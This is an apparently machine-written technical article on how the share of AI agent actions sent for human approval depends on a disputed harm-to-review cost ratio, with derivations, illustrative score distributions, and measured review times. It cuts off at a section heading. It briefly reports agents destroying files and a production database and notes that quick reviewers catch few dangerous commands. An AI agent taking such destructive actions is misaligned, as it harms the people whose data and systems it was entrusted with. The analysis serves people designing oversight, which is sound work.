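# How the share of AI agent actions sent for human review depends on a disputed cost ratio

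## The review rule and the ratio it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and moving money. It is now usually a language model with access to tools. Some actions do damage, and some of that damage is irreversible. A common safeguard is the approval gate. The agent proposes an action, and a second program (the scorer) estimates how risky it is. If the estimated risk is above a set level, the action waits until a person approves or rejects it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists approval of individual actions among the main controls against "excessive agency", the gap between what a system is supposed to do and what its permissions allow.

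An agent can produce actions much faster than a person can check them, so it matters which ones are sent for review. The usual rule is to review an action when its expected harm exceeds the cost of the review. Applying the rule requires knowing how many times worse a harmful action is than a review, and informed people can disagree about that number by a factor of a hundred or more. Such a disagreement can change the amount of reviewing slightly or enormously, depending on factors the rule doesn't specify.

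*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a typical gate for coding agents. A guard program scores each proposed action from 0 to 100 and sends everything at or above a threshold to a person. The penalty is 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked and 1 for stopping a safe one. Turan acknowledges that the 50:1 ratio is a chosen value, and that a less extreme one would have moved the policy with the lowest total penalty away from "escalate everything".

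### From two expected costs to a threshold

The derivation uses four quantities. The *harm cost*, H, is the loss if a harmful action goes through unreviewed. The *review cost*, c, is the cost of having a person check one action. The *risk score*, p, is the estimated probability that an action does harm. The *catch rate*, d, is the probability that a reviewer stops a harmful action they review.

Suppose first that the action runs without review. It costs H with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the average cost is pH.

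Now suppose a person reviews the action. The review costs c whatever the reviewer finds. The action is harmful with probability p, and the reviewer lets a harmful action pass with probability 1 − d, so the average cost is c + (1 − d)pH.

Review is the cheaper course when

c + (1 − d)pH < pH.

Taking (1 − d)pH from both sides leaves c < dpH, and dividing by dH gives p > c/(dH). The *cost ratio*, R, is harm cost divided by review cost, H/c. In terms of R, review pays when

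p > 1/(dR).

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, the risk score above which an action goes to a person. It is 1/R for a reviewer who catches everything. It doubles for a reviewer who catches half, because each review then prevents half as much harm. If dR is less than 1, the threshold is above 100% and no action goes to review, because reviewing even an action certain to do harm would cost more than it saves.

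The threshold depends on the two costs only through their ratio, so the unit, whether dollars, euros or hours of work, makes no difference. Nor does the threshold depend on the *base rate*, the share of actions that are harmful. Two organisations with the same R and d should use the same threshold, even if one's agent hardly ever does harm and the other's does harm daily. The number of actions above the threshold will differ between them.

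### A coding agent and two estimates of harm

Take a coding agent that makes 10,000 actions a day, in a company where a review costs $2. One party puts the harm cost at $200, perhaps thinking of an afternoon spent restoring files. Another puts it at $20,000, perhaps with a lost production database in mind. With a perfect reviewer, the rule gives them these thresholds:

| | Harm cost | Cost ratio | Threshold | Expected harm of an action that scores 0.5% |
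|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | $200 | 100 | 1% | $1: let it run |
| High estimate | $20,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | $100: review it |

The parties would all review every action scored above 1% and allow every action scored below 0.01%. They disagree about the actions scored in between, and we can't tell from the cost figures how many of the 10,000 actions those are. There might be none. But if the scorer gave every action 0.5%, the low estimate would lead to no reviews and the high estimate to 10,000 reviews, which would cost $20,000 a day.

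The *review rate* is the share of all agent actions that go to a person. It depends on the base rate and two error rates. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the scorer flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it does not flag. The miss rate excludes harmful actions that a reviewer sees and approves, which the catch rate covers. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the miss rate 20% and the false-alarm rate 5%. Then 8 of the day's 10 harmful actions go to review, along with about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The review rate is about 5.1%, and the reviewer spends nearly all their time on harmless actions.

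Estimates this far apart are easier to compare by ratio than by difference. A *decade* is a factor of ten, so the two estimates, which differ by a factor of 100, are two decades apart, and so are their thresholds. Risk scores are *log-uniform* over a range if every decade in it contains the same share of them, so that as many actions score between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%.

*Regret* is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice had the true ratio been known. If the earlier action that scores 0.5% runs unreviewed and the harm cost is really $20,000, the expected cost is $100. A review would have cost $2, so the regret is $98. If a person reviews the action and the harm cost is really $200, the company spends $2 to avoid an expected loss of $1, so the regret is $1.

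### What has to hold for the rule to work

The derivation treats p as a true probability, so the scores must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of actions scored 1% do harm, for example. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in the estimates shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. If the scorer states every risk 0.1 percentage points too low, the low-estimate party in effect reviews actions with a true risk above 1.1% instead of 1%. The high-estimate party reviews those above 0.11% instead of 0.01%, which is eleven times its intended threshold.

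Calibration is also much harder to check at very low error rates. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the formula for how many error-free cases in a row are needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below a given level. The formula, which assumes independent cases, gives 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Collecting 30,000 cases would take three full days of the agent's output even if every action were scored at 0.01%.

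The exact value of a score matters only near the threshold. Under a related rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), once a probability is known to exceed a cut-off of 0.8, learning whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 does not change the decision. But when the dispute over the threshold spans a hundredfold range, the scores have to be good across that whole range. The dispute is no reason to adjust the scores, say by inflating them for caution. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the true probability gives the lowest avoidable expense at every cost ratio. Any caution should therefore be applied when setting the threshold.

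The rule also evaluates each action alone, as if letting one through did not affect the next. There is some evidence against this. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, give the example of a coding agent that misreads a failing test, edits the wrong file, and then misdiagnoses the next problem because its own edit produced misleading output. They compared statistical models of agent errors that use the record of earlier incidents with otherwise matching models that do not. The models with the history made better predictions on held-out data from two sources: 78 coding sessions containing 52 incidents, and a benchmark of multi-step tasks with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the labels for the coding sessions are provisional. A scorer can easily take recent incidents into account by raising p after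 an error, but correcting the harm cost is harder. If an error makes later errors more likely, the harm cost of an early action should include some of the damage that follows from it, and the parties may disagree about how much.

The rule also requires costs to be additive. Ten harmful actions must cost ten times as much as one, which fails if the tenth bankrupts the company. The five-hundredth review of the day must cost the same as the first and be as likely to catch a harmful action, which fails if reviewers get tired.

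### Actions that differ in severity

The last assumption, that one ratio fits all actions, looks the least realistic. Deleting a customer database does more harm than deleting a scratch file. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the cost of a mistake varies by transaction. Lonkar describes the same kind of variation between the fields of a financial document and concludes that a single confidence threshold is not generally optimal.

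Changing what the score measures fixes most of this. One harm, such as losing the production database, serves as the reference, and H is its cost. The severity of every other harm is a fraction of the reference harm's. The risk score p is then the action's expected harm as a fraction of the reference harm, which equals probability times relative severity. The expected loss from an unreviewed action is still pH, so the algebra does not change.

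Suppose the agent proposes a force-push (a command that overwrites the shared history of the code) with a 2% chance of doing one-twentieth of the reference harm, for a score of 0.1%. It also proposes a database migration with a 0.5% chance of doing the full reference harm, for a score of 0.5%. A party that puts the reference harm at $200 expects losses of $0.20 and $1 and reviews neither action. A party that puts it at $20,000 expects losses of $20 and $100 and reviews both. A party that puts it at $1,000 has a threshold of 0.2% and reviews only the migration. All three rank the two actions the same way but set different thresholds for review.

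So even when the actions vary widely, a dispute over the overall scale of harm still moves one common threshold, as long as the parties agree on relative severity. If one party thinks a leaked password is worse than a lost database and the other thinks the reverse, their disagreement can't be represented by a single threshold.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea is about as old as machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem. Highleyman (1962) described a machine that may reject a character as unrecognisable when its decision would be unreliable, and did not count the rejection as an error. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the optimum version of this reject option and a general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection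 rate. Later researchers call this version Chow's rule, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021).

In its modern form, the rule sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at some fraction of that, and the machine rejects whenever its chance of being wrong is at least that fraction. If the error costs H and the rejection costs c, the fraction is c/H, which is 1/R, the threshold for a perfect reviewer. A machine choosing between two classes is wrong at most half the time if it picks the more likely one, so rejection is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. But an agent's action can be harmful with any probability up to 1, so a perfect review can be worthwhile at any R above 1.

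Elkan generalised the cost side. His starting point is a table with four entries, the costs of flagging and of passing a case that is truly positive or truly negative, and he showed that for the purpose of decisions the whole table comes down to one number. Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem*, write out his threshold. In the vocabulary of review it reads:

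(flag harmless − pass harmless) / (pass harmful + flag harmless − pass harmless − flag harmful)

Flagging a harmless action costs c and passing it costs 0. Passing a harmful action costs H, and flagging it costs c + (1 − d)H. With these costs, the formula reduces to c/(dH), the same threshold as before.

People often charge the review cost only for false alarms, although a review takes the same few minutes whether or not the action turns out to be harmful. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold then becomes 1/(1 + R). At a ratio of 100 this lowers the threshold only from 1% to 0.99%, but at a ratio of 4 it lowers it from 25% to 20%. Elkan criticised a well-known set of German credit data for a similar mistake. Its cost table assigns a cost to refusing a good borrower but none to refusing a bad one, although refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash either way.

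Several works from 2026 apply the rule to language models and documents in slightly different forms. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's version, an agent should escalate when its probability of being correct falls below 1 − 1/R, so at a ratio of 4 it must be at least 75% sure to act without review. They also test how closely language models follow this rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* inverts the ratio, giving the review cost as a share of the loss that review prevents. An answer with a 30% chance of a fault goes to review if the share is 20%, but not if it is 40%.

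Lonkar's version, for document processing, differs more from the derivation above. The derivation assumes that the reviewer misses a fixed share of the errors, whereas Lonkar assumes that review leaves a fixed probability of error in every field, including fields that were almost certainly right before review. This leftover probability therefore adds to the threshold instead of multiplying it. With a leftover of 0.1%, the two parties in the running example would review when the probability of error exceeded 1.1% and 0.11% respectively, so their hundredfold disagreement about harm would change the threshold only tenfold. Lonkar says that someone must estimate the loss, the review cost and the leftover error, or set them "through a documented policy process".

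## Mathematical analysis: why the spread of risk scores decides the sensitivity

In the coding-agent example, how much the dispute changes the review rate depends on how many of the agent's actions have risk scores in the contested band, between 0.01% and 1%. The formulas assume a reviewer who catches everything. For any other catch rate d, dR replaces R.

### Counting the actions between two thresholds

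Write v(R) for the review rate at cost ratio R, so that

v(R) = share of actions with p > 1/R.

Now take two ratios, with R1 smaller than R2. The larger ratio has the lower threshold, so every action that goes to review under R1 also goes to review under R2. The extra reviews under R2 are the actions that score above 1/R2 but not above 1/R1. Subtracting one review rate from the other gives

v(R2) − v(R1) = share of actions with 1/R2 < p ≤ 1/R1.

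The proof only counts scores. It doesn't use calibration, the base rate or any fact about harm. A company can therefore use a log of past scores to plot its review rate against every possible cost ratio, before anyone settles what a harm costs and without knowing which actions turned out badly. If the actions are independent, a log of 10,000 scores is enough to estimate a review rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

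This also means that a higher ratio can never lower the review rate. Lonkar similarly proves that the share of documents accepted without review cannot rise as the required confidence rises, but warns that the error rate among accepted documents need not fall. It does fall when the scores are calibrated. But if a scorer gives its lowest scores to some of the most harmful actions, a higher ratio sends more harmless actions to review and leaves a larger share of harmful ones among those not reviewed.

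For small changes in the ratio, it helps to work in decades. Let s be the base-10 logarithm of the score, so that a score of 1% has s = −2 and a score of 0.01% has s = −4. The threshold sits at −log10 R. If the ratio rises by a small fraction of a decade, the threshold moves down by the same fraction and the rule picks up the actions in that sliver. Their share is the width of the sliver times the density of s there. Writing g for that density,

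dv / d(log10 R) = g(−log10 R).

The slope of the review rate, plotted against the logarithm of the cost ratio, equals the density of log scores at the threshold. If that density is 20% of actions per decade (a tenfold range of scores), raising the ratio by a tenth of a decade, or 26%, adds about 2 percentage points to the review rate. The shares in all the decades add up to 100%, so an agent whose review rate is very sensitive to the ratio in one range must be insensitive to it in others.

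The score includes relative severity, so if some of an agent's mistakes are a thousand times more severe than others, its scores are widely spread even when all its actions are about equally likely to go wrong. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) derives an expression of the same form for the choice between an agent and a chat tool. In that model, the share of tasks for which the agent is the better choice is the share whose failure cost is above a cut-off.

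Medicine has an ongoing dispute of this kind over the drug tamoxifen. Guidelines recommend it to women whose estimated risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, but *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff et al., 2025) reports that there is no consensus on what the threshold should be. The historical figure is 1.66%, the literature often cites 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. The highest is only about 1.8 times the lowest, or a quarter of a decade. By the identity, the share of women whose treatment depends on the dispute is the share with an estimated risk between 1.66% and 3%, which can't be calculated from the thresholds alone.

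### Four illustrative distributions

The table gives the review rate for four invented distributions of scores. The average score equals the base rate if the scores are calibrated and all harms are equally severe.

| Distribution of risk scores | Average score | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from one in a million to 1 | 7.2% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Power law: share above p is 0.00001/p | 0.013% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
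| Lognormal: median 0.0001, standard deviation one decade | 0.14% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| Two clusters: 99% near 0.00001, 1% near 0.3 | 0.30% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The log-uniform scores span six tenfold ranges with a sixth of the actions in each, so every tenfold rise in the cost ratio adds 16.7 percentage points to the review rate. Under the power law, the lowest score is 0.00001, and a tenth as many actions score above a level when that level is ten times higher. The review rate is therefore proportional to the cost ratio until it reaches 100%.

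The logarithms of the lognormal scores follow a bell curve centred on −4. A threshold of 1% lies two standard deviations above the centre, where there are few actions, and a threshold of 0.01% lies at the centre. The slope rises from 5 points per decade at the 1% threshold to 40 at the 0.01% threshold.

With the two clusters, changing the ratio within the disputed range doesn't change the review rate, because no action has a score near the corresponding thresholds. The rate stays at 1% until the ratio approaches 100,000, where the threshold reaches the large cluster and the rate jumps to 100%. Someone who tried a few ratios between 10 and 50,000 would get 1% each time and could easily conclude that the ratio didn't matter.

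A response can also look large or small depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a multiple. Suppose each agent takes 10,000 actions a day. As the cost ratio rises from 100 to 10,000, the log-uniform agent goes from about 3,300 reviews a day to 6,700, a rise of 33 percentage points but only a doubling. The power-law agent goes from 10 reviews a day to 1,000, which is a rise of less than 10 points but a hundredfold increase. The extra reviews cost about $6,700 a day for the first agent and $2,000 for the second, so percentage points are the right measure for a budget. The multiple matters more for staffing, since one person can do ten reviews a day alongside other work but not a thousand.

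The average risk score is a poor guide to how sensitive the review share is to the cost ratio. The two-cluster and lognormal agents have averages within about a factor of two of each other, but across the disputed range of cost ratios, the share of actions sent for review stays at 1% for the two-cluster agent and goes from 2.3% to 50% for the lognormal agent. The log-uniform case is convenient for algebra, but its average is alarming because it means that one action in fourteen would do harm if all harms were equally severe.

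We need measured scores from deployed systems, not just algebra, to determine which of these distributions, if any, describes a real agent. The scores must also be fine-grained, because coarse scores from a language model would turn any smooth curve into a series of steps.

### An agent without risk scores

Without a scorer, all actions look alike, so the best estimate of each one's risk is the base rate, b. The rule is then to review everything if b is above 1/R and nothing otherwise. With a base rate of 0.1%, the switch from nothing to everything comes at a ratio of 1,000, so one party reviews nothing and the other reviews everything, as they would if every action scored 0.5%.

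Scores can remove this sensitivity and much of the cost. The two-cluster agent has an average score of 0.30%, so at a ratio of 1,000, the rule would send every action for review without scores, but sends only 1% with them. The harm from unreviewed actions costs about as much as reviewing another 1% of actions, so the total cost falls by 98%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains a model of the case without scores in which the step can soften. Let a be the share of actions that run without review and h the expected harm of one unreviewed action, which is bH if only the base rate is known. Errors can spread through later actions that nobody reviewed either, so the model multiplies h by 1 + βa, where β measures how strongly errors spread. The expected cost per action is

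T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

If β is zero, the cost is a straight line in a, and the cheapest choice is at one end or the other. With β above zero, the curve bends upwards. Setting its slope, −c + h + 2βha, to zero gives

a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

whenever that lies between 0 and 1. Some actions then run unreviewed and others go to a person, although nothing distinguishes them. If h is above c, everything goes to review, as before.

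The book illustrates the formula with β = 1.5, and one of its results is wrong. For an agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost, the book gives a* as 0.78 and advises reviewing about a fifth of actions. The formula gives (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67, which means reviewing a third of actions. The book's figure would be right for a harm of 0.30 times the review cost. Its result of 0.08 for a harm of 0.8 times the review cost follows from the formula.

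Spreading errors turn the step into a ramp, but a narrow one. With β = 1.5, the review rate climbs from 0 to 100% as h/c rises fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, this corresponds to cost ratios from 250 to 1,000, so the party at 100 still chooses no review and the party at 10,000 still chooses total review. In general, the ramp covers a factor of 1 + 2β. Stretching it over a hundredfold range would take a β of 49.5, meaning an unreviewed action would do about 50 times as much harm when the agent runs freely as when people review almost everything. The book presents the model as conceptual and says that nobody has estimated its parameters, so we don't know whether any real agent has a β of 1.5, let alone 49.5.

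### How much a wrong ratio costs

A large shift in the review rate does not necessarily cause a large loss. If R is the true cost ratio, an action with a risk score of exactly 1/R costs the same on average whether or not a person reviews it, and the two costs are nearly equal for actions with scores close to 1/R. In units of one review, a reviewed action costs 1 and an unreviewed action with risk score p costs pR on average. The regret from a wrong decision is the difference, |pR − 1|, which grows as p moves away from 1/R.

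Let x be the true ratio divided by the ratio the company uses. If the company's ratio is too low, x is above 1, its threshold is x/R instead of 1/R, and actions scored between the two run unreviewed when they should not. For log-uniform scores from one in a million to 1, the density of ln p is 1/13.8, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. The regret per action is then

(1/13.8) × ∫ (pR − 1) dp/p, from p = 1/R to p = x/R,

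and the integral works out to

regret = (x − 1 − ln x)/13.8.

If the company's ratio is too high, x is below 1, and the company needlessly reviews actions scored between x/R and 1/R. Each needless review has a regret of 1 − pR, and integrating gives the same formula. The formula holds as long as both thresholds lie within the range of the scores.

A ratio ten times too low costs the company the price of 0.48 reviews per action, and one ten times too high costs it 0.10, although the review rate moves by 16.7 percentage points in both cases. When the ratio is too low, the company saves 0.167 per action on reviews but lets through harm worth 0.65. When the ratio is too high, it spends an extra 0.167 but prevents harm worth 0.065, which recovers more than a third of the extra spending. A needless review wastes at most the price of one review, whereas a missing review can cost up to x − 1 times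 that price.

Smaller errors in the ratio add little cost. If the coding agent's scores were log-uniform and its company used twice the true ratio, the company would do about 500 extra reviews a day. These would cost $1,000 and prevent about $720 of expected harm, for a net loss of $280. At a true ratio of 1,000, the best possible policy costs about $11,400 a day in reviews and residual harm, so the error adds a little over 2%.

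Other distributions give different losses. The table shows how the review rate changes when the true ratio is 1,000 but 100 or 10,000 is used instead. It also gives the regret, measured in reviews per action.

| Distribution | Review rate, using 100 | Regret | Review rate, using 10,000 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | −17 points | 0.48 | +17 points | 0.10 |
| Power law | −0.9 points | 0.014 | +9 points | 0.067 |
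| Lognormal | −14 points | 0.27 | +34 points | 0.22 |
| Two clusters | none | 0 | none | 0 |

For the power law, the asymmetry is reversed, and the high ratio causes the larger loss. The decade of scores just below the correct threshold holds ten times as many actions as the decade just above it, so the needless reviews far outnumber the missing ones. The loss of 0.067 more than doubles this agent's total cost, which is only 0.056 reviews per action under the best policy.

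So it isn't generally true that, for a given true ratio, erring high is cheaper than erring low. A more robust asymmetry appears when we compare the two parties' mistakes with each other. Take a contested action with score p. Trusting the low ratio, R1, when the high one, R2, is correct costs pR2 − 1. Trusting the high ratio when the low one is correct costs 1 − pR1. The first mistake is the larger whenever

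p > 2/(R1 + R2),

which is about 0.02% for ratios of 100 and 10,000. Contested actions run from 0.01% to 1%, so wrongly trusting the low estimate is worse for all of them except those within a factor of two of the bottom. Even for the power law, which has half of its contested actions in that bottom stretch, the low estimate costs 0.36 reviews per action if it is wrong and the high estimate 0.09.

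### Small errors and clustered scores

An approximation works for small errors under any smooth distribution of scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write the expected cost as an integral over the density of the scores and differentiate it with respect to the threshold. The derivative is the density at the threshold times the difference between the cost of reviewing and the cost of not reviewing an action with that score. This difference is zero at the best threshold, so the cost curve is flat there and a small error adds little to the expected cost.

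To get its size, measure each action's distance from the correct threshold by y, the natural logarithm of pR. The regret of a wrong decision is |e^y − 1|, which is close to |y| when y is small. If the density of ln p near the threshold is f, the total regret is about f times the integral of y from 0 to ln x, or

regret ≈ ½ f (ln x)².

In decades, the loss is 1.15 times the slope of the review rate times the square of the error in the logarithm of the ratio. The shift in the review rate and the loss therefore both depend on the same density, but halving the error halves the shift and quarters the loss.

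For a twofold error and log-uniform scores, the approximation gives 0.017 reviews per action. The exact values are 0.022 if the ratio is too low and 0.014 if it is too high. For a tenfold error, the approximation gives 0.19, while the exact values are 0.48 and 0.10, so it is of little use for disputes as wide as the one in the running example.

Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, obtains the same square law in a mirror-image problem, where the probability is fixed and the thresholds are spread out. The preprint had AI assistance and has not been peer reviewed, but this step is ordinary calculus. Sharma also proves that the law fails if a single threshold has positive probability, because the regret from a small error is then proportional to the error itself, and no multiple of the squared error can bound it.

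The two-cluster agent shows the equivalent failure for scores. Suppose every action in its large cluster has a risk score of exactly 0.00001, the true ratio is 110,000 and the company uses 99,000. The company should review every action but reviews only 1% of them, and the regret is 0.99 × (1.1 − 1), or about 0.1 reviews per action. With log-uniform scores, the same error would produce a regret of only 0.0004. Even with two clusters, the loss is modest compared with the change in workload, because the company skips 9,900 reviews a day that would have cost $19,800 and is about $2,000 worse off overall.

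### Miscalibrated scores act like a different ratio

So far the cost calculations have treated p as a true probability. Suppose instead that the scorer reports q = kp, so that every score is k times too high. The rule reviews an action when q is above 1/R, which means when p is above 1/(kR), so inflating the scores by k has the same effect as multiplying the ratio by k. With scores inflated tenfold and a ratio of 1,000, the review rate is 67% instead of 50% for the log-uniform agent and 10% instead of 1% for the power-law agent. The regrets are those in the table for a company that uses 10,000.

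Errors in the ratio and in the risk scores multiply, so they can cancel. A company that sets its ratio at a third of the correct value, and whose scores are three times too high, still reviews the right actions. Correcting only one of the two errors is therefore risky.

Many other distortions can be cancelled in a similar way. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that miscalibration causes regret only where it changes a decision, and that the regret there is proportional to the distance between the calibrated probability and the correct threshold. If the true frequency of harm never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold removes this regret as completely as recalibrating the scores would. Both methods require an estimate of how scores relate to frequencies.

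When the distortion isn't a constant factor, though, the size of the correction depends on the cost ratio. Suppose the scorer reports the square root of the true probability, so that a true 0.01% appears as 1%. A nominal ratio of 100 then has the effect of 10,000, and a ratio of 10 has the effect of 100. If the true probabilities are log-uniform over six decades, the reported scores cover only three, and the review rate rises by 33 percentage points per decade of the ratio instead of 17. A scorer that compresses its scores like this makes the review rate look more sensitive to the cost dispute than it would be with accurate scores.

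*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) separates two kinds of damage to predictions by testing decisions first with an old threshold and then with a new one chosen for each set of predictions. If the predictions are too high but still in the right order, decision quality is poor with the old threshold and recovers with the new one. If the order is wrong, no new threshold can fully repair the decisions.

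Scores can also be calibrated on average and still hide differences that matter, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss. For example, a scorer might give 0.5% to equal numbers of two types of action, one with a true risk of 0.01% and the other with 0.99%. The score is right on average, but at a ratio of 1,000 the rule reviews both types, and each review of the lower-risk type wastes the equivalent of 0.9 of a review. Because both types have the same score, only a better scorer can separate them, not a different threshold.

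Often nobody knows whether the scores are too high or too low. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, given only a limit on the calibration error. In their medical example, the correct threshold is 5% because treating a sick patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. A patient scored at 4% would go untreated if the score were exact. But missing a needed treatment because the score is too low would hurt the patient more than getting a needless one because it is too high. They show that allowing for calibration error lowers the threshold in this way when the costs are lopsided enough. Approval gates with cost ratios in the hundreds or thousands are far more lopsided than this example.

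Better training doesn't necessarily lower the expected cost at the disputed cost ratios. Scorers are usually trained to minimize log loss, which Flores and colleagues explain is the expected cost above that of a perfect forecaster, averaged evenly over the log-odds of the cost ratio. That average includes ratios that no party to the dispute holds. In the breast-cancer data from Flores and colleagues, a model modified to work at a 2% threshold had a worse log loss than the unmodified version (0.193 against 0.155), but a lower average cost over the contested range of 1.66% to 3% (0.0123 against 0.0153).

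Statin prescribing is a large real-world example of scores changing while the threshold stays fixed. Doctors in the United States decide whether to recommend statins partly from an equation that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the older equations overstate current risk by 40% to 80%. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* applied the older equations and their replacement to 50,123 primary care patients. The average estimated risk was 7.5% with the older equations and 3.6% with the replacement. Among the 36,430 patients not already on statins, the number eligible fell by 78.2%.

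That is a steeper response than under the power law in the table, where halving the scores would halve the number above the threshold. The comparison is rough because the new equations also use different predictors, which changes how patients rank as well as how high they score. Because so many patients could lose eligibility, there has been discussion of using a lower threshold with the new equations. If the new scores are accurate, lowering the threshold means judging untreated heart disease to be worse, relative to the burden of treatment, than the old threshold implied.

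## Documented costs: how wide the disputed range is

The running example uses invented costs of $2 for a review and $200 or $20,000 for a harm. We can estimate these costs better for coding agents, because researchers have timed people checking agents' actions, the US government publishes developers' wages, and hundreds of public reports describe what agents have broken. For one kind of review, these sources support cost ratios from about 140 to 52,000, although the upper figure depends on an assumption about how many customers one outage affected.

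### What a review costs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a mean wage of $71.20 an hour for US software developers in May 2025. This excludes benefits, so an hour of a developer's time costs the employer more.

The quickest reviews come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In one arm of the experiment, 34 people allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, taking 142.1 seconds in total on average, or about 8 seconds per action. The tasks were everyday ones, such as arranging an airport trip, and the study excluded people who work in software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) timed volunteers on email, document and purchasing tasks. Their median decision time was 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds when they also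 saw a log of the agent's earlier actions.

Two other studies are closer to programming. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) had 20 people with coding-agent experience answer questions about records of real coding sessions. They needed 99.7 seconds per question with an agent's ordinary logs and 44.0 seconds with a visual version. In *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025), human reviewers took five to seven minutes per pull request (a proposed set of code changes).

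| Task | Time | Cost at $71.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny a consumer assistant's action | 7.9 s | $0.16 |
| Answer a conventional approval prompt | 16.3 s | $0.32 |
| Answer a prompt with a log of earlier actions | 38.6 s | $0.76 |
| Answer a question about a coding agent's log | 99.7 s | $1.97 |
| Review a pull request | 5–7 min | $5.93–$8.31 |

The invented $2 review costs about as much as reading a coding agent's log with some care. The most expensive review in the table costs about 50 times as much as the cheapest, so "the cost of a review" is ambiguous until the company says which kind it means. The same developer may do both careful and quick reviews. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type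 of agent action without looking closely.

### What the harm costs

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. It classes 158 as confirmed incidents, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Among the incidents and attacks with known recoverability, 31% were easy to recover from and 29% took substantial effort. The other 40% were unrecoverable, including 17% with a partial loss, such as work not yet saved to the project's version history.

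A much larger incident happened at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider. The company lost months of data and had a 30-hour outage.

These losses are in data and hours, not dollars, so any harm cost requires assumptions. Three estimates, each priced at official wages, are:

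- **Low:** a developer loses uncommitted work that takes four hours to redo. The four hours are an assumption. The harm cost is 4 × $71.20 = $285.
- **Middle:** one developer works through a 30-hour outage like the one at PocketOS. The harm cost is 30 × $71.20 = $2,136.
- **High:** the same outage also stops one worker at each of 100 customers for 30 hours. The number of customers and the idle time are assumptions, and the wage is the US mean for all occupations, $33.54. The customers lose 100 × 30 × $33.54 = $100,620, which brings the harm cost to $102,756.

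Dividing each by $1.97, the cost of a careful look at the log, gives the cost ratios:

| Estimate | Cost ratio | Threshold with a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $285 / $1.97 ≈ 140 | 0.7% |
| Middle | $2,136 / $1.97 ≈ 1,100 | 0.09% |
| High | $102,756 / $1.97 ≈ 52,000 | 0.002% |

The high ratio is about 360 times the low one, or 2.6 orders of magnitude larger. The wage doesn't affect the low and middle ratios, because both the harm and the review are measured in developer time. The middle ratio, for example, is 30 hours divided by 99.7 seconds.

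Across this range, the review rate for the previous section's illustrative risk scores would go from 36% to 79% under the log-uniform distribution and from 0.14% to 52% under the power law. It would stay at 1% for the two-cluster agent.

The range widens if the parties also assume different kinds of review. The low harm cost with a six-minute review gives a ratio of $285 / $7.12, or 40. The high harm cost with a conventional prompt gives $102,756 / $0.32, or about 320,000, which is about 8,000 times higher. This comparison overstates the disagreement because a quick prompt probably also has a lower catch rate, and the threshold depends on dR, the catch rate times the cost ratio. In a test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people answering permission prompts caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. That catch rate would reduce the 320,000 to an effective ratio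 of about 43,000.

The number of customers affects the range more than any of the measured times. With 10 customers instead of 100, the high harm cost would be about $12,000 and the range would shrink to 1.6 orders of magnitude. With 1,000 customers, the cost would be about $1 million and the range would grow to 3.5 orders of magnitude. A hundredfold disagreement is therefore realistic for a coding agent with access to production systems, but less so for one that can only edit files in a project with good backups.

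### Why estimates of harm differ

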